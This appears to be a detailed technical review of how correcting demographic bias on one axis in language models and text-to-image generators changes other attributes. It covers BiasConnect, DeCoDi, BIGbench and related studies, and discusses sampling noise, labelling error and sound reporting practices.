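| Mistral 7B | 88.8%, 77.8% | 47.3%, 72.5% |
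| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6%, 43.3% | 68.0%, 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1%, 85.7% | 66.9%, 75.6% |

The combined score rose because the gains on clear questions outweighed the losses on ambiguous ones. Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability.

Helpful spillovers were more common than harmful ones. Of the 27 scores for untargeted attributes on ambiguous questions, 19 rose and 8 fell. Scores for race rose by 6.6 points in Mistral and 11.6 in Llama.

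These figures measure accuracy, not bias. On an ambiguous question, naming either person is wrong, whether or not the choice fits a stereotype. On questions about physical appearance, the models guessed more often when they should have declined to answer, but the figures don't show whether those guesses favored stereotypes. The training may have made the models more likely to name someone, which helps on clear questions and hurts on ambiguous ones. But that can't fully explain the results, because the models improved on both kinds of questions about race.

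Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that training and testing on the same benchmark makes it hard to separate learning about fairness from learning the format. A comparison model trained on similar questions with no social content would have helped. Their results for Qwen also contain errors, including a p-value of 1.611, when p-values can't exceed 1. The physical appearance figures are at least internally consistent, since the scores for the two halves average to the combined score.

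### Bias that remains when nobody names the group

Most of these language model tests name a group or describe it openly. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, a 2024 paper by Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King, examined what happens when the text only implies the group. The models, which included GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 according to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, read text that didn't mention race but was written in African American English, a dialect associated with Black Americans.

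Gupta reports in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* that language models gave words like "brilliant" and "intelligent" when asked about Black people, but words like "suspicious" and "ignorant" for people who used African American English. Human oversight had reduced the models' overt racism but had no effect on their dialect bias, according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*.

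Both results concern race, so this is residual bias that the usual test misses, not spillover as defined here. A developer who asked only about "Black people" would conclude that the training had worked, but the model would still be prejudiced against someone who writes to it in the dialect.

Paraschou and colleagues describe two further studies of this kind, both from 2025. Bai and colleagues found that models trained to be explicitly unbiased still form biased associations. Sun and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 70B with and without alignment training, which teaches a model to follow its developers' values. When the context was ambiguous, the aligned model often failed to represent race in its early layers. This probably kept its safety training from preventing biased answers.

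Bai and colleagues found evidence that covert bias persists. Sun and colleagues go further and conclude that alignment increased it. In both studies, the training was general rather than aimed at a single axis of bias, so neither shows how correcting gender bias, for example, would affect racial bias.

### What carries over to image-text models

Vision-language models are the closest match to language models, because they also answer in words. Preference training on gender could make them more likely to guess about a person in an unclear photograph, as it seems to have made language models more likely to guess when answering written questions about physical appearance. Shortcut switching could also occur. If a correction stops a captioning model from using a kitchen as a clue that the cook is a woman, the model may rely more on the cook's apron. The same could happen in the models that label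 generated images.

A more basic difference is that a language model can decline to answer or leave a doctor's gender unstated, while an image generator has to draw someone, who will usually have an apparent gender, age and skin colour. The composition effect, which comes from changing who is drawn, has no counterpart in a multiple-choice test, because each question stands alone.

The percentages don't apply to generators either. Chen and colleagues measured whether a classifier treats existing people equally, but a generator creates the people, and they receive no favourable or unfavourable decision. Shortcut switching also requires a right answer that several clues can predict, and a request for "a doctor" has no right answer about gender.

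Two of the mechanisms do apply to image generators. Balancing a set of training images by gender can make it less balanced by age or race, as Fair-SMOTE can do with records of people. The two techniques that Chand and colleagues used to subtract a bias direction work like the edits to text embeddings in image generators, so both have the problem of overlapping directions. As with ICAT, a score that combines bias with image quality or faithfulness to the prompt can fall because the images got worse, even when they are no more biased.

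## How can a change on an untargeted axis be measured?

To measure a spillover, a researcher generates images before and after a correction, labels both sets on every axis and checks where the results differ. The main difficulty is telling a real shift from chance variation and labeling errors.

### The steps of a test

Shukla and colleagues built BiasConnect for this purpose. It starts from a neutral prompt for each occupation, such as "A photo of a musician", and adds counterfactual prompts for each of the eight axes, including two for gender, three for age and six for ethnicity. Each occupation has 26 counterfactual prompts. With 48 images for each of these and for the neutral prompt, one occupation takes 1,296 images, and the full set of 26 occupations takes 33,696 for each model.

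A test can find changes only on the axes it measures. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), a thesis that covers the same research, compares images of "an old man at a church" with images of "an Asian old man at a church". The men in the first set are white, grim and seated, while those in the second are Asian, smiling and upright, in brighter scenes. BiasConnect's eight axes include expression but not posture or lighting, so it would miss those two changes.

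BiasConnect then labels each image by putting questions to MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model. The first question is whether the image contains a person, and BiasConnect discards images without one. The other questions are mostly multiple choice, such as "What is the age group (young, middle, old) of the person?"

A developer can produce the "after" images by applying the correction method and generating a new batch. BiasConnect avoids this by pooling counterfactual images, such as equal numbers of male and female musicians, and counting the ages in the pool. The same images work for every pair of axes, so a developer can look for likely spillovers before choosing what to correct.

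### From labels to a score

BiasConnect defines bias as the distance between the mix of labels on an axis and a target distribution, which is an even split unless the user sets another. It uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a set of piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one set into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels:

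W₁(D, D*) = min Σ γ(x, y) × |x − y|

Here D is the mix of categories in the images, D* is the target mix, γ(x, y) is the share moved from category x to category y, and |x − y| is the distance between those categories. The minimum is over all ways of turning D into D* by moving shares.

Suppose 90% of the musicians are men and the target is 50%. If the two categories are one unit apart, 40% of the images have to move one unit, so the distance is 0.4. The largest possible distance is 0.5, when everyone has the same gender. Dividing by this maximum puts the score on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (complete bias), so these musicians score 0.8.

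Intersectional Sensitivity is the bias on an axis before the correction minus the bias on that axis after it. A negative score therefore means that the axis moved away from its target. The invented musicians whose share of old people fell from 45.5% to 27.5% when gender was balanced give:

| | Share who are old | Distance from an even split | Bias after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before balancing gender | 45.5% | 0.045 | 0.09 |
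| After balancing gender | 27.5% | 0.225 | 0.45 |

The Intersectional Sensitivity is 0.09 − 0.45 = −0.36. Shukla and colleagues report the same two bias scores for their generated musicians, although they sorted the musicians into three age groups instead of two. The thesis also reports that the balanced images contained fewer older people.

With three or more categories, the distance depends on how far apart the categories are, which the paper doesn't specify. If young, middle-aged and old are one step apart in that order, a set of only middle-aged musicians scores 0.67, because nobody has to move more than one step. If all three groups are equally far apart, the same set scores 1.

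The published numbers fit equal spacing. *Bias Connect*, the earlier version of the paper, didn't scale its scores. In the later version, the effect of athletes' ethnicity on gender went from -0.198 to -0.40, the effect of librarians' clothing on emotion from 0.115 to 0.31, and the musician score from -0.16 to -0.36. Their magnitudes grew by factors of about 2, 2.7 and 2.25, for axes with two, four and three categories respectively. Scaling would produce these factors if the unscaled bias were the average gap between each category's share and its target.

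This means that a shift from young to old on the age axis counts no more than a shift from young to middle-aged. It also means that the two musician scores are probably the same result on two scales, so at least one of the scores is likely attributed to the wrong generator.

A different distance measure can make the same skew look much smaller. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 47,040 prompts, scores each axis by the cosine similarity between the generated mix and the target, rescaled so that a perfect match gets 100. When the target is an even split, a generator that draws only men gets 85.4, and one that draws 90% men gets 89.0. A spillover that would look large in BiasConnect might therefore lower the BiasIG score by only a few points.

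The last step is to arrange the scores in a matrix. Each row is a targeted axis and each column is a measured axis, so the diagonal holds each correction's effect on its own axis. With eight axes, the other 56 scores measure effects on untargeted axes. The matrix needn't be symmetrical, since balancing gender may change the ages much more than balancing age changes the genders.

An even split is a strange target for some axes. The disability axis has four categories: fit, blind, using a hearing aid and using a wheelchair. An even split would make three quarters of the doctors in generated images blind, hearing aid users or wheelchair users. Few developers would want that, but BiasConnect counts any shift towards it as an improvement.

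### Do the estimates predict real corrections?

Shukla and colleagues obtained the correlations of 0.65 with ITI-GEN and 0.95 with rewritten prompts by correcting each axis in turn for all 26 occupations. The ITI-GEN figure is an average, and the correlation was higher for musicians (0.91), lawyers (0.82) and accountants (0.81). The test with rewritten prompts was nearly circular because it used almost the same prompts as the estimates.

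The ITI-GEN figure is also weaker evidence than it appears. The estimate is the initial bias minus the simulated bias, and the outcome is the same initial bias minus the bias after the real correction. If the first batch of musicians happened to have unusually even ages, both scores for age would be too low. Sharing the initial bias creates a correlation between the scores even when the method has no predictive power. If the three biases were unrelated but varied equally, the correlation would still be 0.5. A better check would use one batch of neutral images for the estimate and a new batch for the outcome.

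The earlier version reported an average correlation of 0.696 between estimated and real spillovers, counting only the pairs of axes that passed a significance test. The results ranged from 0.399 for pharmacists to 0.997 for nurses, but the figure for nurses comes from five pairs. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size, so it would be 1 even if every real spillover were half as large as estimated. BiasConnect is therefore a reasonable way to decide which axes to examine, but a developer still has to measure bias on those axes after the correction.

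### Sampling noise

Suppose half of the musicians that a model generates are women. The standard error of the share of women in a batch of 48 images is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 48) = 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points. In about 95% of batches, the share of women will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, or between roughly 36% and 64%.

Comparing two batches is even noisier. About one time in 20, two batches of 48 images from the same unchanged model will differ by more than 20 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 770 images per batch.

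Many studies use no more images than BiasConnect does. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) tested GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 and three other generators with 20 images per prompt. That sample size would widen the 95% range for any single prompt to 28–72%, though averaging over the study's eight types of object reduces the noise in the overall results. *FairImagen* (2025), which proposes a mitigation method, answers "NA" to a checklist question about error bars and significance tests, an answer the checklist reserves for papers without experiments.

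A margin of error isn't hard to calculate. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) treats the share of biased images as the parameter of a binomial distribution, like the probability of heads for a weighted coin. It then computes confidence intervals with the Clopper-Pearson method, which is cautious and works for small counts. For example, if a batch of 48 images contains no old women, the 95% interval for their true share runs from 0 to 7.4%, so their absence from that batch doesn't show that the correction eliminated them.

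Noise also inflates the bias score, because a distance can't be negative. Even if a model truly divided musicians evenly among three equally spaced age groups, a batch of 48 would give an average bias of about 0.12. The musicians' initial score of 0.09 is therefore no higher than a perfectly balanced model would usually get.

The inflation shrinks as the number of images grows, so BiasConnect's simulated scores are slightly skewed towards showing improvement. The pool for gender has 96 images, so the same balanced model would score about 0.09 after the simulated correction, and balancing gender would seem to improve the age score by 0.03 or 0.04 even if the age distribution stayed the same. For ethnicity, which has six groups and a pool of 288 images, the false improvement would be about 0.07.

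The musician score of -0.36 is much larger than this and in the opposite direction. Its standard error is roughly 0.13, so it would be hard to dismiss as chance if Shukla and colleagues had chosen that comparison in advance. But they chose it from thousands of scores as an illustration, and the most striking of thousands of scores tends to overstate the true effect.

Shukla and colleagues checked the effect of sample size by discarding images. In the earlier version, removing 16 of the 48 images changed the scores by 8%, while removing 40 changed them by 79%. They concluded that more than 48 images would add little. The scores were more sensitive in the later version, where removing only eight images changed them by 10.5%. Both checks understate the noise because the smaller sets came from the same 48 images, and a new batch could differ from all of them.

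The remedy is to use the uncorrected model as its own baseline. A researcher can generate several batches from it with different starting noise, treat one as "before" and another as "after", and calculate Intersectional Sensitivity as usual. Any score other than zero is then due to chance. If 95% of these scores lie between -0.2 and 0.2, a score of -0.1 after a real correction is no evidence of harm. The batches need to be the same size as those in the real comparison so that the inflation is the same.

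Another way to reduce noise is to use more prompts. Luo and colleagues generated eight images per prompt and found that their overall scores hardly changed when they used only one image, because the averages cover so many prompts. But averaging across prompts can hide opposite effects. If a gender correction makes musicians younger and nurses older, the overall age distribution may not change.

### Testing many pairs of axes

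With 56 pairs of axes and 26 occupations, BiasConnect produces 1,456 spillover scores per model. Even if no correction had any effect, about 73 of these scores would look significant to a researcher who accepted every result with a p-value below 0.05.

Shukla and colleagues dealt with this in the earlier version by requiring a p-value below 0.0001 on a chi-square test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance. At that threshold, fewer than one false result is expected among the 1,456. Between five and 14 pairs passed for each of the seven occupations they listed. When they pooled all the occupations, they lowered the threshold to 0.00005 and ignored scores between -0.03 and 0.03.

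A threshold this strict misses many real effects when the samples are small. If 40% of the male musicians and 20% of the female musicians were old, a comparison of 48 images of each would typically give a p-value of about 0.03.

The chi-square test detects whether age differs between images of male and female musicians, not whether it differs between the original and balanced sets. If the model already drew equal numbers of men and women, their ages could differ greatly and balancing gender would still change nothing.

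The later version gives the full matrix without this filter. Shukla and colleagues separately counted how often ITI-GEN made an untargeted axis worse, including every score below zero, however small. Chen and colleagues similarly counted any increase in a classifier's bias. Both counts include changes due to chance, so they mean little without a baseline from the uncorrected model. It would be more reliable to name a few pairs of axes in advance and treat the rest as leads for a second test.

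### Labelling errors and categories

Automatic labels are much better for some axes than for others. Luo and colleagues had ten trained annotators label 1,000 generated images, then measured how often six models gave the same labels:

| Labelling model | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2% | 88.5% | 32.4% |
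| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100.0% | 78.9% | 61.5% |
| InternVL | 100.0% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL after fine-tuning | 100.0% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

The fine-tuning used 195,028 photographs of faces labelled by race, sex and age. Without this fine-tuning, a test could measure a gender correction almost perfectly and still badly mismeasure its effect on age.

The comparison doesn't include MiniGPT-v2, the model BiasConnect uses. Shukla and colleagues cite an error rate of 18% for it in their earlier tool, TIBET, and expect a lower rate with their multiple-choice questions. They found it nearly perfect on gender, surroundings and emotion, but less reliable on the other axes when an image was ambiguous.

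A test measured how much wrong answers affect the Intersectional Sensitivity scores. Randomly replacing 5% of the answers (13,478 of 269,568) with wrong ones changed the scores by 10%, and replacing 10% changed them by 17.3%.

Random labelling errors mostly blur the differences between groups, but errors that depend on the group are more serious because they can make a spillover appear where there is none. Suppose half of the men and half of the women in a set of images are old, but the labelling model mistakes one old woman in five for a young one. If the share of women rises from 10% to 50%, the share of people labelled old falls from 49% to 45%, even though the true share stays at 50%. On BiasConnect's scale, that drop is an Intersectional Sensitivity of -0.08.

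Human labels can reveal this kind of error if they cover the right axis. In *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, one person classified the gender of every image in batches of 48, before and after ITI-GEN, and the results agreed with the automatic scores. But gender is easier to label correctly than age or race, so a check for spillovers should cover all three and compare the error rates for men and women.

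The choice of categories also limits what a study can detect. Luo and colleagues used only "male" and "female" because they judged that nobody can reliably infer a non-binary gender from appearance. With only those two categories, a correction that made many figures androgynous could look like one that produced equal numbers of men and women. They also left out Hispanic people because that group includes many racial appearances, whereas Shukla and colleagues made Hispanic one of six ethnic groups, so the two studies' results on race are not directly comparable.

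Discarding images can also distort the results. When Shukla and colleagues used ITI-GEN to correct two to five axes at once, 92.8% of the images contained a recognisable person, compared with 99% when they rewrote the prompts. If the failures happen more often for one group, leaving them out changes that group's measured share.

### Combinations of attributes

Intersectional Sensitivity compares marginal distributions, so despite its name it can miss skew in how attributes combine. For example, a set of 50 young women and 50 old men has a bias of 0 on both gender and age, even though it contains no old women or young men.

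Researchers can apply the same distance to the four combinations instead. With a target of 25% each, half of the images in that set would have to move to another group. The maximum is 75%, so the bias is 0.50/0.75, or 0.67.

Measuring combinations of attributes takes many more images. Gender, age and ethnicity form 36 combinations in BiasConnect, so 48 images would average 1.3 per combination. Researchers can limit the number of images needed by choosing a few combinations in advance, such as age within each gender. The shares within each group also let them separate the composition effect from a change in portrayal. Comparing images generated from the same starting noise can help detect a change in portrayal by showing what happens to an individual picture.

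### What a sound test should report

At a minimum, a convincing test of spillover should report:

- the exact prompts and axes, including which pairs of axes the researchers chose to test before seeing the results, and some prompts that played no part in developing the correction
- the target distribution for each axis, with a reason for choosing it
- the number of images for each prompt, before and after the correction, and how many were unusable
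- the share of each category before and after, with confidence intervals, because a single distance doesn't show which group gained or lost
- the scores from repeated runs of the uncorrected model, and how many comparisons the researchers made
- the labelling model's accuracy on each axis, checked against human labels separately for each group and on images from both before and after the correction
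- the main combinations of attributes, such as age and race within each gender
- the effect on the targeted axis, since a correction that barely changed gender would have little opportunity to change anything else

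## What happens to other groups' shares when an image generator is balanced on one axis?

Balancing an image generator on one axis can change other groups' shares by tens of percentage points. In one experiment, making generated CEOs younger cut the share of White CEOs from 94% to 53%. Harmful changes also occur, but in the broadest experiment so far they were no more frequent than chance could explain.

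### The ITI-GEN experiment

Shukla and colleagues ran that experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used ITI-GEN, which adds learned tokens to a prompt, to correct each of their eight axes separately for 26 occupations, making 208 corrections. After each correction, they generated new images, labelled them on every axis and calculated Intersectional Sensitivity, which is negative when an axis moves away from an even split. The targeted bias fell in most cases, but 29.4% of the scores were negative.

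That count includes every score below zero, however small. Shukla and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining 70.6% improved and how many stayed the same.

Chance alone would produce many negative scores. Suppose a correction has no effect on an axis with two categories, and there are 48 images before it and 48 after. The two batches will rarely match exactly, so the score will usually be a little above or below zero, with equal probability. If the true split is 50/50 or 90/10, about 43% of scores will be negative. If the split is 99/1, the batches will match more often, and about 26% will be negative.

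The reported 29.4% lies between these figures, so a correction with no side effects could have produced it. It could also include a few large harms among hundreds of trivial changes. An axis that is already completely skewed can't get worse. If every generated nurse is a woman, no correction can increase the gender bias. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often ITI-GEN causes harm, and ITI-GEN may have helped other axes more often than it hurt them.

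### Pairs of axes and differences between models

The individual examples in the same research are estimates from counterfactual prompts, including the scores for athletes' ethnicity and gender (-0.40) and for librarians' clothing and expressions (+0.31). These scores are predictions of a correction's effect, not measurements of it.

Shukla and colleagues give two more examples in the earlier version of the paper. For salespeople, they estimated that varying ethnicity would diversify clothing more than asking for varied clothing would. For computer programmers, they compared generated images with photographs from the internet. Balancing gender made body types more varied in the photographs but less varied in the generated images, which came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 according to the text and version 1.4 according to a caption. The comparison suggests that a generator can link two attributes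 in a way that real photographs don't, although it used only 48 images of each kind.

No single axis caused most of the side effects. Across all 26 occupations, age had the most influence on other axes, and gender was one of the most affected. But among the seven occupations that Shukla and colleagues list separately, the most influential axis was disability for doctors, nurses and politicians, and ethnicity for scientists and chefs.

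Shukla and colleagues compared generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, Flux-dev, Kandinsky 2.2 and Playground 2.5, by pooling the images from all 26 occupations. Kandinsky 2.2 had the most stable age distribution when other axes changed, and changing body type affected other axes least in Playground 2.5. They recommend choosing a model based on which axis matters most to the user. They don't rank the models overall, so the comparison doesn't show whether newer generators have fewer spillovers.

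Newer generators aren't consistently less skewed. When Luo and colleagues asked for "an attractive person", Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated women in 89.7% of the images and White people in 78.8%. The later SDXL generated women in 69.4% and White people in 94.7%. SDXL was closer to an even split on gender but more skewed toward White people. The two models differ in many ways, so this isn't evidence that reducing the gender skew increased the racial skew.

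### CEOs, firefighters and nurses

Counts of people before and after a correction are more informative than a single score. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025) reports such counts for a method called DeCoDi, tested on SDXL.

DeCoDi steers the image away from a written description of the bias. At each step of generation, the model predicts the noise in the image three times: with no prompt, with the user's prompt, and with the description of the bias. The three predictions are combined as

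prediction = N + 7.5 × (P − N − B)

where N is the prediction with no prompt, P is the prediction with the user's prompt, and B is the influence of the biased description, including some carried over from earlier steps. Subtracting B pushes the picture away from whatever the description contains. The push begins only after the first few steps, so that the general composition can form first.

The researchers used DeCoDi to reduce age bias in images of CEOs, race bias in images of firefighters and gender bias in images of nurses. For each occupation, they generated 200 images with the original model and 200 with DeCoDi, using a fixed list of random seeds. Two people labelled every image without knowing which model had made it. The table combines their labels, so each percentage is out of 400 labels.

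| Share before and after | CEOs, corrected for age | Firefighters, corrected for race | Nurses, corrected for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.5%, 3.5% | 1.3%, 0.5% | 99.5%, 13.0% |
| White | 94.0%, 52.8% | 88.5%, 11.3% | 77.8%, 54.5% |
| Black | 0.0%, 17.5% | 9.8%, 46.8% | 17.3%, 42.3% |
| Asian | 5.0%, 19.8% | 0.0%, 0.8% | 3.5%, 2.0% |
| Indian | 1.0%, 10.0% | 1.8%, 41.3% | 1.5%, 1.3% |
| Young | 1.3%, 87.5% | 68.5%, 26.5% | 71.8%, 9.8% |
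| Middle-aged | 43.0%, 12.0% | 31.5%, 72.8% | 26.3%, 56.8% |
| Elderly | 55.8%, 0.5% | 0.0%, 0.8% | 2.0%, 33.5% |

The side effects were mostly helpful if the target is an even split. On BiasConnect's scale from 0 to 1, with equally spaced categories, the CEOs' racial bias fell from 0.92 to 0.37 and the nurses' age bias fell from 0.58 to 0.35. The nurses' racial bias and the CEOs' gender bias also fell slightly. The firefighters' age bias rose from 0.53 to 0.59, because a mostly young group became a mostly middle-aged one, and their gender bias rose from 0.98 to 0.99. With 200 images per batch, both increases could be due to chance.

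Results were worse on the axes that DeCoDi targeted. The generated CEOs went from mostly elderly to almost all young, which raised their age bias from 0.48 to 0.81. The nurses went from 99.5% women to 87% men. Among firefighters, the White majority became a small minority, but there were still almost no Asian firefighters. DeCoDi has no target distribution, so it can keep shifting the images after the groups are balanced.

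Some side effects may come from the wording of the descriptions, which GPT-4o wrote. The description of female nurses includes "young female", so DeCoDi was steering away from youth as well as from women. The one for elderly CEOs includes "white hair" and "older man". The text encoder might respond to "white" as a race as well as a hair colour, but nobody tested this. The description of White firefighters doesn't mention age, so the firefighters' shift from young to middle-aged is a clearer case of spillover.

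### Three correction methods on the same benchmark

BIGbench, a 2024 benchmark by Luo and colleagues, compared three debiasing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two change the prompt. FairDiffusion looks up words such as "firefighter" in a fixed list and adds a demographic term, one attribute at a time, in preset proportions. PreciseDebias uses the language model Llama 2 to recognise words for people, so it handles more prompts. By default, it follows the demographic proportions of the United States.

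The third method is fine-tuning. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) generate a batch of images during training and use classifiers to estimate the gender or race of each face. They then calculate the smallest set of changes that would give the batch the target distribution, and train the model to make them. For example, if 7 of 10 faces are male and the target is an even split, the method selects the two male faces closest to the boundary between the classifier's categories and trains the model to draw women in their place.

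A second part of the training penalises differences between each new image and the one the original model produces from the same starting noise. The penalty is strongest for images that already show the desired group. This should limit unintended changes to other groups' shares. However, the method measures similarity with CLIP and another image model, DINO, and Shen and colleagues warn that both may be biased.

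Luo and colleagues report conflicting results on whether PreciseDebias improved racial balance while worsening balance on sex and age. In their overall results, the race score rose from 85.24 to 96.58 with PreciseDebias, where 100 is a perfect match to the target, while the sex score fell from 96.85 to 94.92 and the age score from 79.02 to 78.65. But their detailed results give race scores of 83.71 for prompts about personal characteristics, 83.79 for occupations and 85.22 for social relations, which can't average 96.58. In those results, the race score fell slightly for all three kinds of prompt.

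The race scores of the other two methods have the same problem, as does FairDiffusion's sex score. *BiasIG*, the 2026 successor, repeats the overall scores without a breakdown by attribute for the three methods. The results for occupations alone, which at least don't depend on the faulty averages, are mixed:

| Method, on occupation prompts | Sex score | Race score | Age score |
|---|---|---|---|
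| No correction | 97.17 | 84.71 | 77.97 |
| FairDiffusion | 96.60 | 83.90 | 80.07 |
| PreciseDebias | 92.46 | 83.79 | 76.07 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.92 | 86.34 | 78.95 |

PreciseDebias's sex score may have fallen because its target differs from the benchmark's. BIGbench compares the sexes and ages of people in occupations with American employment figures, but PreciseDebias uses the same population proportions for every prompt. If it makes half of all bricklayers women, its score falls because few real bricklayers are women. The results for different prompts fit this explanation. On personal characteristics, where the benchmark's target is the world population, PreciseDebias raised the sex score from 94.78 to 98.95. Its combined score for sex, race and age fell by 5.9 points for production jobs and 5.1 for construction and maintenance jobs. The same images might have counted as an improvement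 if the benchmark's target had been an even split.

For race, PreciseDebias also targets the makeup of the US population while BIGbench uses that of the world population, so PreciseDebias could match its own target exactly and still lose points on BIGbench.

Fine-tuning had no such trade-off on occupations. Luo and colleagues describe it as aimed at gender and race, and the scores for both rose. The score for age, which was not targeted, also rose, but only by about one point. The researchers also found that the method produced more people of ambiguous gender when it corrected several attributes at once, and some of the apparent gain in gender balance could come from those images.

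For prompts about social relations, such as "teacher and student", fine-tuning raised the sex score from 97.29 to 98.76 but lowered the race score from 86.93 to 82.15 and the age score from 77.57 to 72.32. One likely reason is that these prompts ask for two people. During training, the method corrects only the largest face in an image, so it doesn't directly control how the other person looks.

### When a prompt names a group

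Many corrections add a demographic word to the prompt, so that word's effects on other axes matter even when no one has run a full correction. In the clearest case, the share of women among tennis players generated by SDXL-Turbo fell from about half to 22% when the prompt asked for South Asian players.

Most of the percentages reported for these players match whole numbers of images out of 320, which suggests that each version of the prompt produced about 320 images. If so, the drop for South Asian players is far too large to be chance, and the smaller drop for Black players probably isn't chance either, but the slight rise for White players could be. Luo and colleagues suggest that the training data contain few South Asian women playing sports. They present tennis as an example, so the result doesn't show how often naming a race has such a large effect.

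With couples, a generator may be unable to draw some combinations at all. In both versions of the benchmark, all eight generators failed to produce "one East Asian husband with one White wife", but they could mostly produce a White husband with an East Asian wife. Luo and colleagues cite American marriage data to argue that the two pairings are similarly common. For prompts about spouses or friends, the generators drew the requested attributes correctly 54% to 73% of the time, compared with 91% to 98% for occupations.

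This can defeat a correction that assigns races at random. Suppose a service requests all four pairings of White and East Asian husbands and wives equally often. If the model draws two East Asian people whenever the prompt specifies an East Asian husband and a White wife, half of the husbands will still be White, but only a quarter of the wives will be.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that emotional prompts also changed which groups appeared among generated faces, in broadly similar ways across models. A developer who adds "sad" or "serious" to some prompts to vary generated librarians' expressions might therefore also change their ages, genders or races.

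The same research found imbalances that a single-axis count can miss. Even with neutral prompts, an average of 16.5 of the 24 combinations of attributes were almost absent. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces, a quarter of their share of the population. The emotional prompts shifted the combinations further, in ways that the separate totals for each attribute didn't reveal. The research didn't test a correction, so these results indicate a risk for methods that add emotional words, rather than a measured side effect.

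### Was the bias exposed or created?

The results fit the five possible outcomes with varying degrees of certainty:

| Result | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| Varying athletes' ethnicity skews gender (estimate) | Bias exposed |
| Naming a race reduces the share of women among tennis players | Bias exposed, if naming the race doesn't itself change the portrayal |
| Varying librarians' clothes varies their expressions (estimate) | Bias reduced on both axes |
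| Correcting CEOs' age diversifies race | Racial bias reduced, age overcorrected |
| Correcting firefighters' race changes the largest age group | Racial bias partly removed, age shift exposed or created |
| Correcting nurses' gender diversifies age | Age bias reduced, gender overcorrected |
| Fine-tuning improves sex but worsens age in social relations | Bias moved, whether by exposing old bias or creating new |
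| Generators fail to draw one kind of mixed couple | Residual bias in a combination |

The table omits the 29.4% from the ITI-GEN experiment because that figure only counts negative scores and doesn't show what changed. None of these results shows concealed bias, because detecting it requires testing the corrected model on different prompts.

The athletes and librarians are easy to classify because both scores come from the uncorrected model. Pooling that model's images can show how it already portrays each group, but not any bias that new learned tokens or weights would create.

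Comparing totals before and after a real correction has the opposite weakness, because it detects both exposed and created bias but can't tell them apart. For example, if DeCoDi changed only the balance between White and non-White firefighters, about 75% of the original White firefighters must have been young, but only about 20% of the non-White ones. If more than about 20% of the original non-White firefighters were young, DeCoDi must have changed the portrayal too.

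The labels that Kupssinskü and colleagues collected could help answer this, since both annotators recorded race and age for every image. A table of ages within each racial group would allow a rough check, although the original batch contained only about 23 non-White firefighters. The labels wouldn't help with the nurses, because the original batch had about one man in 200 images, too few to show how old SDXL normally makes male nurses.

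Shukla and colleagues' data can also be used to separate the two, because they include both estimates based on the uncorrected model and results from actual corrections for the same occupations and axes. Where ITI-GEN made bias on an axis much worse than estimated, the excess would point to a change in portrayal, provided it was larger than the noise in both measurements and both came from the same version of the generator. The published correlation of 0.65 summarises how well the estimates and results agree but doesn't identify the pairs of axes for which they diverged.

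## Does mitigation change how the added groups are portrayed?

Correcting who appears in an image often changes the scene around them too. It is less certain that these changes are stereotyped, because researchers have rarely compared clothing, expressions or settings across groups in corrected images.

In the clearest example, Park and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the "face of successful man with his house". The generated men came from a narrow range of racial backgrounds. Two debiasing methods, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and Interpret Diffusion, produced more Black and Indian men, but they also changed the materials and style of the houses, so that successful men from some racial groups now appeared with poor or run-down homes.

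### Comparing images made from the same noise

Park and colleagues measured such changes by generating 160 images for each of 36 occupations with the uncorrected model, then generating them again with each debiasing method and the same random seeds. A seed fixes the starting noise, so any difference between an original image and its debiased counterpart comes from the correction, not chance.

A segmentation model, which outlines objects in a picture, marked the person in each original image. This mask let the researchers compare the background separately. They used three similarity scores:

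- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares the backgrounds pixel by pixel. Higher is more alike, and 10 extra decibels mean that the average squared difference is ten times smaller.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the backgrounds using features from a neural network, which track human judgments better than raw pixels do. Lower is more alike.
- DINO similarity compares features of the whole image, including the person. Identical images score 1.

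A deviation ratio measures balance, from 0 for an even split to 1 when everyone belongs to one group. The uncorrected model scored 0.71 on gender, so the more common gender made up an average of 85.5% of the images of an occupation. The table gives the results for basic prompts such as "photo of doctor", with the gender correction first in each cell and the race correction second.

| Method | Deviation from balance | PSNR | LPIPS | DINO |
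|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.71, 0.60 | | | |
| Concept Algebra | 0.59, 0.64 | 21.10, 21.47 | 0.117, 0.116 | 0.823, 0.839 |
| UCE | 0.34, 0.27 | 21.04, 21.55 | 0.137, 0.126 | 0.757, 0.787 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.48, 0.29 | 22.62, 18.96 | 0.117, 0.180 | 0.814, 0.709 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.26, 0.16 | 17.18, 16.87 | 0.229, 0.242 | 0.616, 0.584 |
| Entanglement-Free Attention | 0.06, 0.04 | 32.52, 30.93 | 0.041, 0.035 | 0.916, 0.938 |

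Among the older methods, Interpret Diffusion came closest to balance and changed the images most. Park and colleagues attribute this to how it applies the same learned direction to every part of the image, including parts without a person. Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA), the method they propose, did better on every measure. On gender, its average squared difference in the background was roughly 14 times smaller than UCE's.

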